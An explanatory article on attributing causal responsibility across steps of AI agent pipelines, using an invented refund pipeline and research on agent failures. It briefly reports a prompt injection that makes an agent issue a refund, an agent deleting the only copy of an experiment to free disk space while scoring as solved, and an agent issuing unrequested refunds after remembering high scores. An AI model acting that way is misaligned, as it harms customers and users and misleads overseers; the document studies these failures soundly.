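# Causal responsibility for outcomes in multi-step AI agent pipelines

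## What it means to ask which step was responsible

Many AI systems now work in several steps. One call to a language model drafts a plan, another carries it out with tools such as a payment system or a file editor, and a further call may check the result. A pipeline is a sequence of such steps that ends in one outcome. When the outcome is bad, the people who run the pipeline want to know which step was responsible and how much, mostly so they know what to fix. The same question arises when the outcome is good and developers want to reward the steps that contributed to it. Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians have long argued about such questions. Pipelines make them harder because an earlier step changes how likely the later ones are, and because a single trained model often produces all the steps.

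In an invented example, a customer-service pipeline handles refund requests in three steps. A planning step reads the customer's message and decides what to do, an acting step carries out the plan, and a checking step reviews the action and can block it before any money moves. "Harm" means that a refund goes out that should not have. The plan is flawed in 20% of runs. The action is harmful in 80% of runs with a flawed plan and in 10% of runs with a sound one, since the acting step can also make its own mistakes. The checker misses half of the harmful actions, whatever the plan was, and passes every harmless one.

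Harm occurs only when an action is harmful and the checker misses it. The chance of harm is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% after a flawed plan and 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% after a sound one. Since 20% of plans are flawed and 80% are sound, the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 12%.

| Plan | Action | Checker | Share of runs | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flawed | harmful | misses it | 8% | yes |
| flawed | harmful | blocks it | 8% | no |
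| flawed | harmless | passes it | 4% | no |
| sound | harmful | misses it | 4% | yes |
| sound | harmful | blocks it | 4% | no |
| sound | harmless | passes it | 72% | no |

The run to be explained belongs to the top row: all three steps went wrong, and the refund went out.

### Policy, trace and outcome

A model's policy is the rule, fixed by its trained weights, that gives the probability of each action in each context. The 80% and the 10% are probabilities under the acting step's policy in two different contexts. Because the policy gives only probabilities, the same customer message can lead to a refund on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday with no change to the system.

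A trace is the written record of one run. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) is a paper on finding the step behind a failure by rerunning the agent. It represents a run as a starting state s₀, then pairs (a₁, o₁), …, (aₙ, oₙ) of an action and the tool's reply, then a score y between 0 and 1 for the outcome. The agent's policy draws each action with probabilities that depend on everything the agent can read at that point.

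The outcome is the state of the world when the run ends, and the agent's own report of it may be wrong. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A run can have more than one outcome, so a question about which step was responsible has to specify the outcome. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. The deletion certainly caused the loss of the experiment, and it may also have helped the agent get the passing score.

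### The pipeline as a structural causal model

A trace contains what happened and nothing about what would have happened otherwise. For that one needs a structural causal model: a set of equations, one for each variable, that fix its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything else that influences the variable, including the random draw from the policy. Let P = 1 mean a flawed plan, A = 1 a harmful action, C = 1 that the checker lets the action through, and Y = 1 harm. Let U_P, U_A and U_C be independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The pipeline is then:

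- P = 1 if U_P < 0.2, otherwise 0
- A = 1 if U_A < 0.1 + 0.7 × P, otherwise 0
- C = 1 if A = 0 or U_C < 0.5, otherwise 0
- Y = A × C

These equations reproduce every number in the table. Once the three noise terms are fixed, the whole run is determined. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use the same construction for groups of agents that act in turn on partial information, and note that some set of equations of this form always exists. Treating the noise terms as independent is an assumption, and it is doubtful when the same model writes all three steps.

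An intervention sets a variable from outside and lets everything downstream respond. Formally, do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. Normally the gas and the igniter determine the height of the flame. Pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it sets the flame directly, which changes how well the meat cooks but doesn't move the gas knob.

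The pipeline behaves in the same way. Setting the plan to be sound, do(P = 0), makes the chance of harm 5%. Forcing the harmful action, do(A = 1), makes it 50%, but the plan is still flawed in only 20% of runs because an intervention affects only later steps. Observing a harmful action, however, gives information about the earlier plan. Harmful actions occur in 24% of runs, and 16 of those 24 percentage points come after flawed plans, so the chance that the plan was flawed, given a harmful action, is two thirds.

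For the plan, observing and intervening give the same rate in this example. Harm follows 5% of sound plans whether the planner or an engineer produced them, because nothing in the example causes errors in both the plan and the later steps. If confusing customer messages did, the runs with sound plans would also be the runs with easy messages, and inserting a sound plan into a run with a confusing message would help less than the observed 5% suggests.

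### Causes in general and the cause of one run

"Which step tends to cause harm?" and "Which step caused the harm in this run?" are separate questions. Philosophers say the first is about type causation ("drowsy driving causes crashes") and the second is about token, or actual, causation ("the drought caused the famine"). *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives examples of each kind holding without the other. When a golfer's ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole, hitting the tree caused that hole-in-one, though hitting trees does not cause holes-in-one in general. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever drunk one. Philosophers dispute which kind of causation is more basic. Engineers don't need to settle that dispute, but they cannot treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

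A flawed plan raises the chance of harm from 5% to 40%. This general fact is useful for deciding where to focus engineering effort, but it does not establish what happened in the run being explained. The acting step also produces harmful actions after one in ten sound plans, and this run could have been one of those cases.

In the structural model, we answer the single-run question by keeping the noise terms at their values from this run, setting P = 0 and solving the equations again. Since all three steps went wrong, U_P was below 0.2, U_A below 0.8 and U_C below 0.5. With a sound plan, the action would still have been harmful only if U_A was below 0.1. Given that U_A was below 0.8, the chance of that is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. The checker would still have missed the harmful action because U_C is unchanged, so there is a 12.5% chance that the harm would have happened anyway. In a fresh run with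 a sound plan, the chance of harm is 5%. It is lower mainly because the checker could catch a harmful action in a fresh run, whereas we know it failed in this one.

The 12.5% depends on the equation chosen for the acting step as well as on the numbers in the table. Suppose that after a sound plan the action is harmful when U_A is above 0.9, instead of below 0.1 as in the original equation. Every number in the table stays the same, but the 12.5% drops to zero. If the acting step draws on independent noise after sound and flawed plans, the figure is 10%. No number of ordinary runs could distinguish these versions, because they differ only in what the same random draw would have produced under a plan that was never made. Triantafyllou and colleagues make the general point that when policies are random, the single-run counterfactual has no unique answer without further assumptions, and the choice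 of equations can change which actions count as causes. In this example, every version that fits the table and keeps the checker's noise independent of the rest gives at most 12.5%, so a sound plan would probably have prevented the harm under any of them. In other pipelines, the choice of equations may change the conclusion.

### Being a cause and being to blame

Asking who deserves blame is different from asking what caused the outcome, but the word "responsible" is used for both. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating four senses. Someone or something is causally responsible for an event by being a cause of it. Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that go with a position. Legal liability means exposure to legal sanction, and moral responsibility covers both being the author of an event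 and being open to moral censure for it.

One bad refund can involve all four kinds of responsibility. The flawed plan was probably a cause of it, and the checking step had the task of stopping it. The company may owe somebody money, and a manager who removed human review to save time may deserve criticism. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems can have tasks but no legal or moral duties, because no legal system treats them as persons and because they cannot choose to act differently. The claim about choice is debatable, but the causal question does not depend on it, since on this account even events and facts can be causally responsible for things.

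Causal responsibility is necessary for moral responsibility and legal liability, so an investigation can sensibly begin with causes, but assigning blame requires more than identifying them. Ashwin George's encyclopedia-style entry *Causal Responsibility* lists the agent's intentions, knowledge, and role as further factors in praise and blame. Whether anyone could have foreseen the harm matters when assigning blame, but not when determining whether a step caused it.

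Porter and colleagues also count an actor as causally responsible if it is a cause of the outcome, even if it is neither the only cause nor the most important one. Several steps can therefore be causally responsible for the same refund, and asking which step was responsible may have more than one correct answer. The extent of responsibility is a separate question, so Triantafyllou and colleagues use a definition of actual cause to identify the critical actions and a method of responsibility attribution to determine how responsible each agent was.

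### The step that did the harm, and the first mistake

The step that does the harm may only carry out a decision made at an earlier step. In a case Shah gives, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. One of the two answers people tend to give when they read a failed trace is the step that did the harm, which here is the tool call that issued the refund. That call moved the money, but it followed mechanically from the decision one step earlier, so a developer who rewrites the code around the call will leave the fault in place.

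The acting step was a cause, since the chance of harm in the example is zero under do(A = 0). But every harmful run contains a harmful action, so naming the action does not distinguish the two thirds of harmful runs that began with a flawed plan from the third that began with a sound one, and the two groups need different repairs.

Data from real agents support this. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the mistakes in agents' traces, then used language models to sort 6,967 of them from software-engineering and computer-use tasks. Faulty actions were the largest category, at 45.1%, but only 35% of them were fresh errors; the rest followed from an earlier problem. Among reasoning errors, 69% were fresh. Models made these judgments by reading traces, two judges agreed only moderately, and nobody intervened on the steps to check them. The results are good evidence that the most common kind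 of mistake often follows from an earlier problem, but weaker evidence about whether any particular mistake does.

The step at which trouble becomes visible is no better a guide. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built a website in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work. Across the failed runs, the error that annotators judged decisive came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of failure came at about step 16.

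Findings like these make the first mistake seem responsible for the failure, and Rahman and colleagues treat it as the event that decides a run. Their data give this default some support, since 69.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake went on to fail. But hard tasks produce both mistakes and failures, so that figure alone does not show that the mistakes caused the failures. In about 43% of the failed runs, there was no single turning point, and the failure built up gradually.

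Mistakes are also common in successful runs. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. (This is compatible with the 30.5% recovery rate implied by the other study, which is a share of runs with mistakes rather than of successful runs.) They therefore define the decisive error as the one that determined the failure, and say that it need not be the first. For example, an agent may make an error at step 3, correct it at step 5, and then, at step 9, make the error that causes the run to fail.

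In the refund pipeline, 60% of flawed plans lead to no harm. The danger of a flawed plan depends on the steps after it. If the checker missed one harmful action in ten instead of one in two, the chance of harm after a flawed plan would fall from 40% to 8% with the same planner. Rahman and colleagues found a similar contrast between real settings. Software-engineering agents overlooked most of their own mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, which the paper attributes to failing tests and error messages that caught what the agents had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but they had less feedback of this kind and solved the task 19% of the time.

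## Steps that raise the probability of an outcome

In the refund pipeline, harm follows 40% of flawed plans but only 5% of sound ones. On a probabilistic theory of causation, C is a cause of E if C makes E more probable, that is, if P(E | C) > P(E), where P(E | C) is the probability of E given that C has occurred. The flawed plan meets this condition, since 40% is more than the overall rate of harm, 12%. Some philosophers instead compare P(E | C) with the probability of E when C is absent, which here is 5%. The two comparisons always agree, because the overall rate is an average of the rates with and without C.

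Christopher Hitchcock surveys probability-raising theories of causation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Probabilistic Causation* (1997). These theories improve on David Hume's older idea that an effect always follows its cause, because they allow for causes that don't always produce their effects. Smoking causes lung cancer although some smokers never develop it. Similarly, a flawed plan in the refund pipeline can cause harm even though most flawed plans there do none.

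We cannot tell causes from effects by probability-raising alone, because it works in both directions. Two thirds of harmful runs began with a flawed plan, compared with 20% of all runs, so harm raises the probability of a flawed plan as well as the reverse. The simplest fix is to require that the cause come before the effect. The philosopher Patrick Suppes called an earlier event that raises the probability of a later one a "prima facie" cause, because it may still turn out not to be a real cause.

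### Barometers and storms

A falling barometer is a prima facie cause of a storm, even though a drop in air pressure causes both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that air pressure drops on 20% of days. The barometer falls on 90% of those days and, because of a fault, on 5% of the others. Storms follow on 80% of the days when pressure drops and on 5% of the others. A storm then follows on 66% of the days when the barometer falls, but on only 7% of the days when it does not.

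A falling barometer raises the probability of a storm without causing it, because low pressure causes both. Hans Reichenbach, who published the first fully developed probabilistic theory of causation in 1956, had a test for such cases. Suppose the chance of a storm is 80% on low-pressure days and 5% on other days, whether or not the barometer falls. In Reichenbach's terms, the pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm, which means that P(storm | pressure and barometer) = P(storm | pressure). On this theory, C causes E if C comes first, C raises the probability of E, and nothing that happened before C or at the same time screens C off from E.

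The restriction to earlier or simultaneous events is necessary because an intermediate step also screens off a cause from its effect. In the refund pipeline, half of all harmful actions lead to harm, whether the plan was flawed or sound. An analyst who looked only at runs with harmful actions would therefore wrongly conclude that the plan made no difference, because a flawed plan raises the probability of harm by making a harmful action more likely. Pipeline logs can also contain barometers. If one model's misreading of a message produces errors in two steps, one error may predict the other without causing it.

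### What to hold fixed

Shared causes can also hide a real effect or reverse its apparent direction. Suppose a company adds a human reviewer who halves the chance of harm on every kind of message. Half of the messages are difficult, and the company sends the reviewer 90% of the difficult ones and 10% of the easy ones.

| Messages | Harm with reviewer | Harm without reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| difficult | 20% | 40% |
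| easy | 2% | 4% |
| all, as the company assigns them | 18.2% | 7.6% |
| all, if the company assigned them at random | 11% | 22% |

In the company's records, the reviewer seems to more than double the rate of harm. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. In response to it, Nancy Cartwright proposed in 1979 that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background context. A context fixes all the other causes of the effect, except those that the candidate cause itself brings about. Here the context includes difficulty, but when the plan is the candidate cause, it excludes the harmful action because the plan brings that action about.

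Applying the test therefore requires already knowing something about what causes what, so the test does not reduce causation to probability. A single exception also disqualifies a cause. John Dupré imagined a rare gene that makes smoking protect its carriers from lung cancer. Under Cartwright's rule, discovering this gene would mean that smoking does not cause lung cancer. Dupré preferred to average over contexts, weighting each by how common it is. This average is given in the last row of the table, and it is also what a randomised trial estimates. Ellery Eells, who thought the average "a sorry excuse for a causal concept", would call smoking a mixed cause in the whole population and a positive cause among people without the gene.

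The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as mostly a dispute about how to use the word "cause", since both sides agree on the probabilities in each context. Someone who runs a pipeline can use the average to predict what will happen if the reviewer sees everything, and the separate rows to see that the reviewer's time is best spent on difficult messages.

### Probability raising under intervention

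The condition is simpler to state in terms of interventions: C raises the probability of E if P(E | do(C)) > P(E | do(not C)). Pushing the mercury down by hand does not bring on a storm, so the barometer reading does not meet this condition. The flawed plan does, because intervening on the plan gives the same rates of harm as observing it. When the contexts include every shared cause and nothing that C affects, the probability under intervention equals Dupré's weighted average. The company could learn the 11% and 22% by assigning messages at random, or it could compute them from its records if it had recorded which messages were difficult.

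Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, argues that causal graphs made much of the earlier debate about probability raising unnecessary. With a causal graph, one can identify which factors to adjust for without assuming that the effect is positive or negative, then estimate its sign and size from the data. For example, philosophers debated whether birth control pills are a positive or negative cause of thrombosis, since the pills raise the risk through a chemical in the blood and lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor. A graph lets one estimate the overall effect and the effect along each route, so it matters little whether the pills are called a positive or negative cause. The same is true of a planning step that makes some errors more likely and others less likely.

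### When the probabilities and the run disagree

Even a correct estimate of a step's general effect can be wrong about a single run. In an example by Deborah Rosen, a squirrel kicks a golf ball in a way that makes it less likely to go into the hole, but the kick causes the ball to go in anyway.

In the refund pipeline, a sound plan can also cause a harmful action, even though sound plans make harm less likely in general. Under the alternative equation for the acting step, noise above 0.9 makes the action harmful after a sound plan. If the noise term is 0.95, the action is harmful after a sound plan but would have been harmless after a flawed one, so the sound plan caused the harmful action.

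One reply is that the kick lowers the chance of the outcome in general but caused it on this occasion. This separates general claims from claims about a single case, but gives no test for the latter. Hitchcock's *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?* instead treats causal claims as relative to an alternative. Suppose the golfer whose ball rebounds off a tree into the hole had sliced the shot. The slice would have lowered the chance of a hole-in-one compared with a clean hit, but raised it compared with not swinging. Likewise, a sound plan lowers the chance of a bad refund compared with a flawed plan, but raises it from zero to 5% compared with a rule that refuses every refund. A claim that a step raised the probability of harm is therefore incomplete without a specified alternative. This does not fully settle the run with the noise term of 0.95, where the sound plan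 made the difference compared with the flawed plan, even though the flawed plan was more dangerous on average.

The opposite error, counting a step as a cause because it raised the probability of the outcome, is harder to deal with. Hitchcock describes two gunmen who shoot at a vase, each with an independent 50% chance of hitting it. The second gunman raises the chance that the vase shatters from 50% to 75%. The vase shatters, but only the first gunman's bullet hits it, so the second shot did not cause the shattering even though it made it more likely.

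A pipeline could produce a similar case. Suppose a flawed plan calls for a refund on order A, which does not qualify, and the acting step mistypes the order number and refunds order B, which does not qualify either. The plan made a bad refund more likely, and one did go out, but it went out on order B because of the typing error.

One of several ways Hitchcock considers to rule out the second gunman as a cause is to describe the effect more precisely. If a man who smokes and sunbathes develops skin cancer, his smoking raised his chance of cancer but not of skin cancer. This approach works well for the refund, because the plan did not make a refund on order B more likely. It works less well for the vase, since the second shot may have slightly raised the chance that the vase would shatter in exactly the way it did.

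Another way is to track the probability over time. At some point before the vase shatters, the second bullet is certain to miss, and from then on it makes no difference. Hitchcock objects that we judge the second gunman's shot harmless without knowing whether such a point exists. We would judge it the same way if the bullet kept some small chance of hitting until the end. This method suits pipelines better than bullets because pipeline traces record each step. Once the acting step has entered the wrong order number, the analyst can check whether the plan still affects anything.

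In some runs, the question of which step caused the outcome may also have no answer. Hitchcock gives the example of two people who pull on a rope. Each would have a 50% chance of breaking it alone, and together they have a 75% chance. If it breaks, it makes little sense to ask whose pull broke it. Two misleading sentences in a prompt may resemble the rope more than the vase, because each makes a harmful action more likely and the model then samples once from its policy.

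### Raising the probability under every policy

So far, the policy of each step has been fixed. Computer scientists who verify systems often want a claim that holds however the agents in them behave. They use a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2022) defines causes as sets of states that come before the effect and raise its probability under every policy that can reach them.

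The definition has two versions. A set of states is a strict cause if reaching each state before the others in the set makes the effect more probable than it was at the start. It is a global cause if reaching the set as a whole makes the effect more probable. Both versions exclude redundant states, which a run can reach only by passing through another state in the set.

Their example has no choices, so there is only one policy. From the start, the system moves to state c₁ with probability 1/3, to state c₂ with probability 1/3, and straight to the effect with probability 1/12. In the remaining 1/4 of cases, the effect never occurs. The effect is certain from c₁ and has probability 1/4 from c₂, so its overall probability is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/2. State c₁ alone is a cause because reaching it raises the probability above 1/2, while c₂ alone is not because reaching it lowers the probability.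 If the system reaches either state, the probability of the effect is (1/3 + 1/12) / (2/3) = 5/8, which is also more than 1/2. The set {c₁, c₂} is therefore a global cause, but not a strict one because it includes c₂, which halves the probability of the effect.

Strict causes suit an engineer who wants a list of states to avoid. Global causes suit the question of which agent's decisions led to the outcome, because all the states in which one agent decides can be grouped as a single candidate cause. The risk, as the example shows, is that an agent can count as a cause because of one bad decision point, even though its other decision points make the outcome less likely.

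The requirement to check every policy is stricter than it first appears. In another example, a run reaches state s with probability 1/2, and otherwise the effect never occurs. At s, the policy chooses between actions α and β. Action α leads to the effect with probability 1/4. Action β leads to the effect or to state c, with probability 1/2 each, and c always leads back to s.

Suppose the policy has no memory, so it chooses the same way at every visit to s. Then a run that has reached c has the same chance of the effect as any run at s. That chance is twice the chance at the start, because half of all runs never reach s. State c therefore raises the probability of the effect under every memoryless policy that reaches it.

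Now let the policy choose β on the first visit and α on the second. The overall probability of the effect is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/16, but after c it is only 1/4. State c lowers the probability, so it is not a cause. Language-model agents normally read the run's history before each step, so their policies have memory, and a test restricted to memoryless policies could give the wrong answer for them.

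Randomness in the policy can also affect whether a step raises the probability of an effect. Suppose one opening action leads directly to the effect, while another leads to c half the time, and c leads to the effect half the time. If the policy always takes the second action, the effect has a probability of 1/4 overall and 1/2 after c, so c raises the probability. If the policy tosses a coin between the two actions, the overall probability is 5/8 but the probability after c is still 1/2, so c again fails to raise it.

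*Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2022) checks every policy so that the causal relation is a property of the system itself. Checking every policy is too strict for most investigations of a trained model. If the acting step in the refund pipeline could follow any policy, it could refuse every refund, and the chance of harm would be zero after any plan. A flawed plan would then not count as a cause, although it is one under the policies the pipeline actually follows.

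The definition also has no test for shared causes. Its global version counts a falling barometer as a cause of storms, because storms follow 66% of falls but only 20% of days overall. The strict version rejects the set of all barometer falls, since the chance of a storm is only 5% when the barometer falls without a drop in pressure. But it still accepts the single state in which the pressure is low and the barometer has fallen. The causes that the definition accepts are prima facie causes in Suppes's sense, and an investigator still has to find out which of them are real.

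### Guaranteed likelihood

Instead of asking whether a step raised the probability of harm, one can measure by how much and use the number as a degree of responsibility. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, examine a measure of this kind for people or machines that act in turn. At each point in the sequence, the guaranteed likelihood is the lowest probability of the bad outcome that is still possible, if the agent or group behaves as well as it can from then on and everything unknown turns out for the best. An agent's contribution is the increase in this number caused by its action:

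contribution = guaranteed likelihood after the action − guaranteed likelihood before it

The measure assigns no probabilities to what other agents will do. Hiller and Heitzig (2021) defend this in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* with the case of a firing squad. They hold that no soldier's responsibility should be reduced, even though each could say that somebody else would almost certainly have shot the prisoner.

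In the refund pipeline, the scores for the same run depend heavily on which steps count as agents. If all three do, a flawed plan contributes nothing because the acting step might still behave well, and a harmful action contributes nothing because the checker might block it. The checker receives the full score of 1 for letting the action through. If only the planner is an agent, and the later steps are chance events with known probabilities, the flawed plan raises the guaranteed likelihood of the outcome from 5% to 40%, so it contributes 0.35.

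Hiller and Heitzig reject the measure for another reason. In their "load and shoot" example, one person may or may not load a gun and then hands it to another, who does not know whether it is loaded and may fire at an innocent victim. If the gun is empty and the second person fires, the guaranteed likelihood of death is zero before and after the shot, so the contribution is zero. If the gun had been loaded, the same decision with the same knowledge would have scored 1. They argue that the shooter should be responsible in both cases.

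This objection is serious for moral responsibility but not for causal responsibility, because firing an empty gun causes no death. Likewise, a checker that approves a harmless action without reading it has caused no harm, though a developer would still want to fix the checker.

Replacing the best case with the worst case gives the right answer for the gun, but not for someone who throws a rock at a window that another person may already have broken. The worst case before the throw is that the window is already broken, so the throw cannot make it worse. Hiller and Heitzig's next measure is the largest increase in avoidable risk across possible situations, with each situation considered separately. Under this measure, the shooter and the rock thrower are both fully responsible, but some agents cannot avoid responsibility whatever they do.

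Hiller and colleagues prove that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable. Two cars approach each other on a two-lane road, and each driver must choose a side without knowing the other's choice. Suppose a measure gives 0 to a choice that ensures safety when the alternative would ensure a crash, and 1 in the reverse case. If the second driver moves right, the score must be 0 or 1 depending on what the first driver did. But the second driver has the same information in both cases, so the measure cannot also give equal scores to the same choice made with the same information. Hiller and colleagues conclude that causation and probability increase are separate grounds for responsibility, which fits both the empty gun and the second gunman.

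### Likelihood gain in an agent's history

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies probability raising directly to the text of a trace. In one example, a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund that nobody requested. The method traces the decision to a stored memory that past refunds had earned high scores.

To find such influences, Qian and colleagues divide the history into parts, such as a user message, a tool result or a piece of the agent's reasoning. They show the model these parts one at a time, in order, and after each one compute the probability that the model would now produce the final action a. The gain of part i is

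gᵢ = log P(a | parts 1 to i) − log P(a | parts 1 to i − 1)

A part has a large positive gain if its appearance made the final action much more likely. The method then ranks the sentences within the highest-scoring parts. A sentence's score is the drop in the action's log-probability when that sentence is removed, plus a measure of how well the sentence alone supports the action.

These scores are causal in a limited sense. They measure how adding text to a shortened history changes how likely the model is to take one particular action next. Changing the text a model reads is an intervention, and the computed probability is the model's actual response to it. Earlier parts of the history stay in place, so a shared cause that appears among them cannot create a false gain.

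The method does not measure a step's effect on the outcome of the run, because it never replaces the step with an alternative and lets the agent continue. Instead, it estimates how likely the model would be to go straight to the final action, although in a real run other steps would come in between. It also explains the action rather than any resulting harm, which may depend on a later checker.

The order of the parts also affects the scores. In the run of the refund pipeline where everything went wrong, the probability of harm rises from 12% at the start to 40% after the flawed plan, 50% after the harmful action and 100% after the checker's miss. In natural logarithms, these gains are 1.20, 0.22 and 0.69. The harmful action has the smallest gain, although no harm is possible without it, because the flawed plan had already made that action likely.

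A later step can also receive the credit for an earlier one. In one test case, an agent protects deliveries from the weather. A user reports a rainstorm, and the agent updates its memory and then moves the delivery from the front door to the garage. The memory update received the highest score, although the user's report prompted it.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on nine traces from the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, eight of which they designed. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to the final action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five had marked it. The method's top-ranked sentence was correct 94.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for removing one sentence at a time. The method agreed well with human readers on this small set of cases, but the readers had not rerun the agent either. A high score is a reason to test a step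 by changing it, but until that is done, the score is only a well-informed guess about what drove the run.

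## How an earlier step makes a later step more likely

In the refund pipeline, a flawed plan raises the chance of a harmful action from 10% to 80%, and a harmful action raises the chance of harm from zero to 50%. The plan's total effect is to raise the chance of harm from 5% to 40%. This increase of 0.35 is the product of the increases at the two steps, 0.7 × 0.5.

Multiplying works here because the plan affects harm only through the action, and the checker misses half of the harmful actions whatever the plan was. If the plan also affected the outcome in another way, the product would omit that effect. The product can also be wrong if the description of the action is too coarse. Suppose flawed plans mostly led to absurdly large refunds, which the checker always blocks, while sound plans occasionally led to small wrong ones, which it often misses. Both count as harmful actions, but the small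 refunds are more likely to get through, so multiplying would overstate the effect of the plan.

When the effects of individual links can validly be multiplied, influence can only shrink or stay the same along a chain, because no link's effect is larger than 1. For example, five links of 0.7 each give a total effect of about 0.17.

### When influence does not carry through

Now suppose the checker also reads the plan, and flawed plans look odd enough to make it check more carefully. After a flawed plan, it now misses only 5% of harmful actions instead of half. The chance of harm is then 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% after a flawed plan, but still 5% after a sound one. The flawed plan therefore makes harm slightly less likely, even though it makes a harmful action eight times as likely and a harmful action makes harm more likely after either plan.

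Someone who saw only the one-point difference might conclude that the planner hardly matters. In fact the plan has two large influences that nearly cancel, as one can see by imagining that the acting step and the checker read different plans:

| Plan the acting step reads | Plan the checker reads | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| sound | sound | 5% |
| sound | flawed | 0.5% |
| flawed | sound | 40% |
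| flawed | flawed | 4% |

### Direct, indirect and total effects

The standard definitions of these influences come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first presented in 2001) defines the total effect as the change in the outcome when one intervenes on the cause and lets everything downstream respond. Here the total effect is the change from the first row of the table to the last, or −1 percentage point.

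A direct effect leaves out whatever passes through a chosen intermediate step, here the action. One version, the controlled direct effect, holds the action at a fixed value. With a harmful action, switching from a sound plan to a flawed one changes the chance of harm from 50% to 5%, a direct effect of −45 points. With a harmless action the direct effect is zero. The natural direct effect instead lets the action be whatever it would have been after a sound plan, and changes only what the rest of the pipeline reads. This is the step from the first row to the second, or −4.5 points. ("Direct" only means "not through the action", since this influence runs through the checker.)

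The indirect effect is the reverse. The action becomes what it would have been after a flawed plan, while the checker still reads a sound one, so harm rises from 5% to 40%, or by 35 points. Nobody can isolate this effect by holding a variable fixed, because there is no variable that would block the direct route. But if the noise terms are independent, ordinary records are enough to calculate both natural effects. Writing a for the action and Y for harm:

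direct = Σₐ [P(Y | flawed, a) − P(Y | sound, a)] × P(a | sound)

indirect = Σₐ P(Y | sound, a) × [P(a | flawed) − P(a | sound)]

Only harmful actions contribute to the sums, which come to (0.05 − 0.5) × 0.1 = −0.045 and 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.35.

These two effects add up to 30.5 points, but the total effect is −1. Pearl proves that the total equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the opposite change, which here is −4.5 − (−3.5) = −1. The total also equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the opposite change. If the acting step has read a flawed plan, switching the checker from a flawed plan to a sound one raises harm from 4% to 40%, and 35 − 36 = −1. These calculations correspond to two routes from the first row of the table to the last. The route through the third row changes harm by +35 and then −36 points, and the route through the second changes it by −4.5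 and then +3.5. Both are correct, and they differ because a careful checker prevents much more harm when there are many harmful actions to catch. In a linear model, the order would make no difference.

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) recommends choosing which effect to count first based on the question. Someone who assumes the plan works through the action, and wants to know whether it also has a direct effect, should count the indirect effect first. With that order, if there is no direct effect, the total effect equals the indirect effect, as in the original pipeline.

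The separate effects are also useful for design. In Pearl's example, a firm deciding whether to conceal a decision from a competitor needs to know what the decision would achieve without the competitor's reaction. Similarly, the company could ask whether the checker should see the plan. If the checker didn't see it, and so never became more careful, harm after a flawed plan would rise from 4% to 40%. Pearl also notes that an effect along one route can be more stable than the total effect. Replacing the checker could change the size or even the sign of the plan's total effect on harm, but it would not change the plan's effect on the action.

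### Errors that lead to more errors

Each language-model step passes mostly text to the next. If every step succeeded with the same probability p regardless of what came before it, t steps would all succeed with probability pᵗ. A model that is right on 99% of steps would then complete 100 steps without a mistake in about 37% of runs.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's reliability stays constant from turn to turn. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. Each turn supplied one more word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as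 the runs went on.

Either the growing length of the text or the model's own mistakes in it could explain this decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote the histories themselves, with a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model properly added the new number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so errors carried forward from earlier turns did not lower the score.

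Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers set that share themselves, so a hard task cannot have caused both the early and the late errors. They call the effect self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after many wrong answers that may be another wrong answer.

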